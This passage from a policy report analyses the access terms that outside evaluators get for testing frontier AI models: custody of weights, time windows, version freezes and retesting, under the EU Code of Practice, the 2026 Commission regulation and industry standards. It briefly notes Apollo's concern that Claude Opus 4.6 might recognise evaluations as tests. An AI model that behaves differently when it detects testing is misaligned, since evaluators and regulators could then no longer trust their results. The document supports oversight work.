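- *On secure hardware at a neutral site.* The weights arrive encrypted and only the protected area can decrypt them, so neither the testers nor the site's operator can simply copy them.
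- *With a divided key.* An independent custodian stores an encrypted copy, and the developer and the custodian each hold part of the key. A thief would need both parts, but the developer could block a test by withholding its part, unless a court or regulator held a spare.

The first is probably best for most pre-release tests, since the developer has to run the model anyway. The others are worth the extra effort mainly when outsiders need assurance that the developer can't refuse a later test. They're also less proven. Cai and colleagues measured the overhead of secure hardware on a model with 8 billion parameters, far fewer than Maverick's 400 billion, and Apollo leaves the technical details of isolated environments to future research.

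### Testing a model after its withdrawal

Anyone who downloaded the released Maverick can still test it, and Meta says it runs on a single server. Based on the public record, only Meta could rerun the experimental version, and only if it kept the weights. Outsiders can study that version's answers in the comparisons LMArena published, but they can't test it on new prompts.

Arena now requires developers to keep a listed model available for at least 30 days. That is long enough to gather votes but may be far too short for an adversarial test, because researchers found KataGo's cyclic weakness three years after its release. A leaderboard can also stop testing a model that is still available. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of LMArena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of the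 models it has retired.

Retesting a withdrawn model can still be useful. If a new attack also works on an old version that passed its tests, the earlier testers missed something, and people should have less confidence in other results from the same procedure. Testing the old version can also help show whether a later change introduced the weakness, as it did with KataGo's older networks.

Storage is a minor obstacle. At one byte per parameter, a model of Maverick's size takes up about 400 gigabytes, and 27 of them would fit on one large hard disk. Preserving the filters, tools and software around the model, and keeping hardware available that can run it, takes more work. The developer also has little incentive to help, because a newly discovered weakness in a product it no longer sells can only embarrass it.

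Outsiders therefore generally need the developer's permission for a retest, unless they are regulators with legal powers, such as the European Commission. They're more likely to get it before the first test, when the developer still wants their verdict. The testing agreement could require the developer to keep the tested version for, say, three years, publish its hash, and let the original testers or a named replacement retest it on the developer's computers. The agreement should also specify who pays.

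## European and industry rules on time, version and access

European rules already contain some of the terms that such an agreement would need. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". In practice, these are the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), written by independent experts, offers one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. Signing doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

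The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). (The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.)

### What the 20 business days cover

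In Appendix 3.4 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to giving each evaluation team enough time to design or adapt its tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

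Twenty days is therefore an example of enough time, not a minimum. A signatory that allows ten days doesn't automatically break its commitment, but it would need a reason why ten were enough. The easiest reason to defend is that the testers already had their tests, as AISI did for Claude Opus 4.6.

The 20 days also cover the whole evaluation, including work that doesn't require the model. A team could spend eight days designing its tests, four running them and eight analysing the results. The model's developer could fairly claim to have followed the example while giving the team four days of access.

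Under the same appendix, the team should have access, where appropriate, to the model's internal states, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained only to be helpful. The team should also get enough computing power to repeat its runs, and engineers to fix bugs or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is.

Appendix 3 doesn't require a version freeze or testing of the final version. It does require results that are reproducible and can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer that changed its model after the test would have to argue that the old results still applied, as Anthropic did for AISI's tests of Opus 4.5.

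### When a developer needs outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent outside evaluators, whom signatories must normally involve as well as their own staff. Signatories may not store or analyse these evaluators' prompts and results without the evaluators' permission. This gives the evaluators some control over repairs, because they can decide whether the signatory sees a successful attack during the test.

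Under one of the Code's two exemptions, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it searches early for qualified ones and finds none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days, which is separate from the 20 days for testing. The Code requires evaluators to have expertise, keep information secure and promise confidentiality, but the details were still unsettled in mid-2026. In June the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be.

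The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually an earlier one from the same developer. It must meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question;
- the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- the developer knows of no other difference, for example in the safeguards, that is likely to raise the risk materially.

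This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It works less well for adversarial weaknesses, since a developer can't list a weakness that nobody has found. KataGo's rule against early passing created a new weakness that quick tests of its playing strength would probably have missed.

The exemption could also allow gradual drift. An exempt model still goes through the developer's own risk assessment, but Appendix 2 doesn't appear to stop it from becoming the reference for the next model. If ten successive models each score 2 percent higher than the last, the tenth scores 22 percent higher than the original, possibly without any outside evaluation. A careful developer would notice, and the exemption lapses if there are other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown, though the developer is the first to judge whether there are.

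### Updates and access after release

Under the Code, each developer gives the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report on why its model's risks are acceptable. The developer must reassess the model if something materially undermines the report's argument. If the cause is a deliberate change, such as further training or access to new tools, the developer must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. It can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

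For a large update, this in effect requires the developer to retest before release. Small repairs are the most likely gap. A developer that adjusts a filter in the week between the test and the launch could reasonably call the change immaterial, and the public would then get a version that nobody had searched for weaknesses. The Code also counts major advances in testing methods as grounds for reassessment, so a new kind of attack could oblige a developer to reassess a model that hasn't changed.

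The developer's report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, so the AI Office can learn how much time they had for testing even if the public can't. The Office may have to wait for this information, because a developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must justify the release but doesn't have to include the evaluators' own reports.

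After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and much better for testers than OpenAI's bounty terms, which include no timeline for publication.

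The Code is weakest on custody of the model. Developers must keep their documentation for ten years but need not keep the model it describes. The documentation should include evidence of the model's identity where available, such as a cryptographic hash if the developer distributes the files. For a model offered as a service, the evidence can be a web address, which, unlike a hash, does not identify a particular version.

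### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer can't refuse such an evaluation, though it could refuse one by a private tester. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces, source code and other technical means. The Commission published a draft regulation with the details in March 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July, and the regulation entered into force on 10 August.

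The Commission can now ask for access to:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the system's state during an interaction, both to inspect it and to modify it;
- anything else the developer's own employees can use.

It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluation, and can set minimum connection speeds. The speed requirement is useful. A slow connection impaired METR's results for o1-preview, and a limit on requests can turn a one-day search into one that takes weeks.

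Each decision under the regulation sets a deadline for the developer to provide access, and the developer can ask to extend it. The regulation sets no minimum length for the evaluation that follows, leaving the duration to the Commission. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, had asked for a minimum matched to the model's complexity and risk, with a right to extend it. The final text requires experts to declare their interests, which Uuk had found missing from the draft.

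This omission matters less than it would in an agreement between a developer and a private tester, because the Commission chooses its own conditions. It can ask for three months if it needs them, and presumably for a version freeze too, although the regulation doesn't mention one. A legal minimum would mainly help it resist pressure to finish quickly.

Uuk also wanted the regulation to cover versions with and without safeguards. The final text mentions neither, but if employees have a version without safeguards, access equal to theirs should include it.

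The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a violation, or later if the violation continues, but the regulation doesn't require developers to keep old versions for that long. In 2030, the Commission might be able to fine the developer of a 2026 model and read the model's records, which are kept for ten years, but the model itself might no longer be available to test.

### What the voluntary texts add

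Private evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published as a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a first version dated 4 December 2025. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard requires that evaluators have at least open-ended permission to query the model, enough computing power to explore, enough time for a thorough assessment, and control over their methods and how they present the results.

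Developers have described their side of the arrangement in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry association's report on its members' practices, and in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The table compares these texts on the four access terms. An empty cell means the text (for AEF-1, the summary) sets no such term.

| Text | Access window | Version | Updates | Custody |
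|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Enough for the work, with 20 business days as an example | Includes one with the fewest safeguards | Reassessment before release of a material change | Developer chooses how to give access after release |
| EU regulation | Deadline for the developer to provide access | | | Commission can demand access to weights |
| AEF-1 (Adan and colleagues' summary) | Enough for a thorough assessment | | | |
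| Frontier Model Forum | Enough for a thorough review | "Representative", or nearly identical for replication | | Developer protects the weights |
| OpenAI playbook | | Report should identify it | | |

Of the European and industry texts, only the Code sets a number of days for testing, so the 20-day norm is a European one.

OpenAI's playbook is mostly about what evaluators should disclose. A report should identify the model, its settings, tools and safeguards, and the budget in attempts, tokens, money and running time. The budget is useful because it lets readers tell a search of 50 attempts from one of 800. But running time is how long the test ran, not how long the testers had access to the model. A report could follow the playbook closely without mentioning that the testers had three days to prepare.

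In an example OpenAI gives, AISI raised a model's budget on simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the end. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. The same caution should apply to a test that ended because the access window closed.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its report that even expert teams might miss new kinds of attack, and that people may discover the most dangerous ones only after release. But it recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". This protects trade secrets, but it can waste a short testing window if testers have to work out something the developer could have told them on the first day. The Forum also suggests giving adversarial testers a list of known weaknesses, which would avoid some of this waste.

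In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes completed the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which UK AISI describes as the network's first. It covers automated evaluations, so it offers little guidance on tests in which people search for jailbreaks.

The network's own joint tests show why custody of the model matters, which the other texts mostly leave out. In the three exercises that Adan and colleagues examined, the institutes that led the testing also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Kenya may still have been able to repeat the evaluation, but an institute that writes the questions while somebody else runs the model would need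 that partner's help to check a surprising answer or repeat the test the next year.

Two research proposals would summarize an evaluation with a short label. *Access levels* run from AL1, where testers see only outputs and get little information, to AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information. *AI Assurance Levels* run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The labels would make reports easier to compare, but readers would still need the dates and the version, since even an AL3 test could have been run on the wrong checkpoint.

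A contract between the evaluator and the developer could fill many of these gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that it cover access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. The paper lists session limits and terms for revoking access among possible security measures. A contract with such terms could also specify when the developer can't revoke access and how long the version must stay the same.

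### Is 20 business days the right number?

Before the Code existed, the researcher Toby Shevlane suggested that rules could set a minimum time for testing an advanced model before its release, including the time outsiders get with it. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, cites this suggestion. The Code's appendix gives no reason for using 20 days as its example.

Some evidence supports a period of about 20 business days, or four weeks. Charnock and colleagues found that three weeks or less is usually too short for developing new methods. Uuk reports that outside evaluators broadly agree that longer access allows more thorough work. Evaluators have an interest in that conclusion, but METR's experience with o1-preview supports it.

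In the earlier tester-weeks model, two testers' chance of missing a weakness falls from 74 percent in three working days to 37 percent in two weeks and 14 percent in four, so the first extension matters more than the second. But if the weakness would take each tester an average of 20 weeks to find instead of four, they would still miss it 67 percent of the time after four weeks (20 business days). Ten testers would miss it 14 percent of the time in the same period, so a rule on testing time is worth little unless the number of testers is also set.

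In the older field of smartcard testing, ENISA's figure for a new chip is three person-months. Two testers working for 20 business days put in about two person-months. Nobody knows how the work needed for a smartcard compares with that for a frontier model, but it would be surprising if the model needed less.

No single testing period suits every risk. Three days were enough for AISI to see that Opus 4.6 refused far fewer research requests than Opus 4.5. A trial in which experts use a model to plan laboratory work may take months to recruit for, run and mark. More days of the same tests won't help if the model recognises them as tests, which was Apollo's worry about Opus 4.6.

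### What a fixed minimum would cost

A strict minimum testing time could delay releases, which now come every month or two at some companies. If the model is safe, users wait without any safety benefit. If a competitor not bound by the rules releases a model in the meantime, the delay may not reduce the public's exposure to the risk.

The Frontier Model Forum also points out a shortage of people who can do the work. If four developers each release six models a year and each model needs one outside team for four weeks, the work takes 96 team-weeks a year, or two teams working full-time. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: biological and other weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If each risk needs its own specialists, the total rises to eight teams, with no time left to invent better tests. Assembling eight teams is possible, but they would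 need steady funding, and they would spend some of their time on models that had barely changed.

Testers can avoid most of the delay by starting on an early checkpoint while the developer finishes the model, as METR did with GPT-5. But under a strict minimum, a developer with a fixed launch date could comply by handing over an unfinished model four weeks earlier, and the testers would spend their full 20 days on a version that nobody will use.

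A default of 20 business days, with a public reason for any departure, therefore seems better than a strict minimum. A developer could justify a shorter window when testers are repeating established tests on a minor update, and testers could ask for a longer one when the model or the method is new. The rule should also reserve some of the 20 days, perhaps five, for testing a frozen final version.
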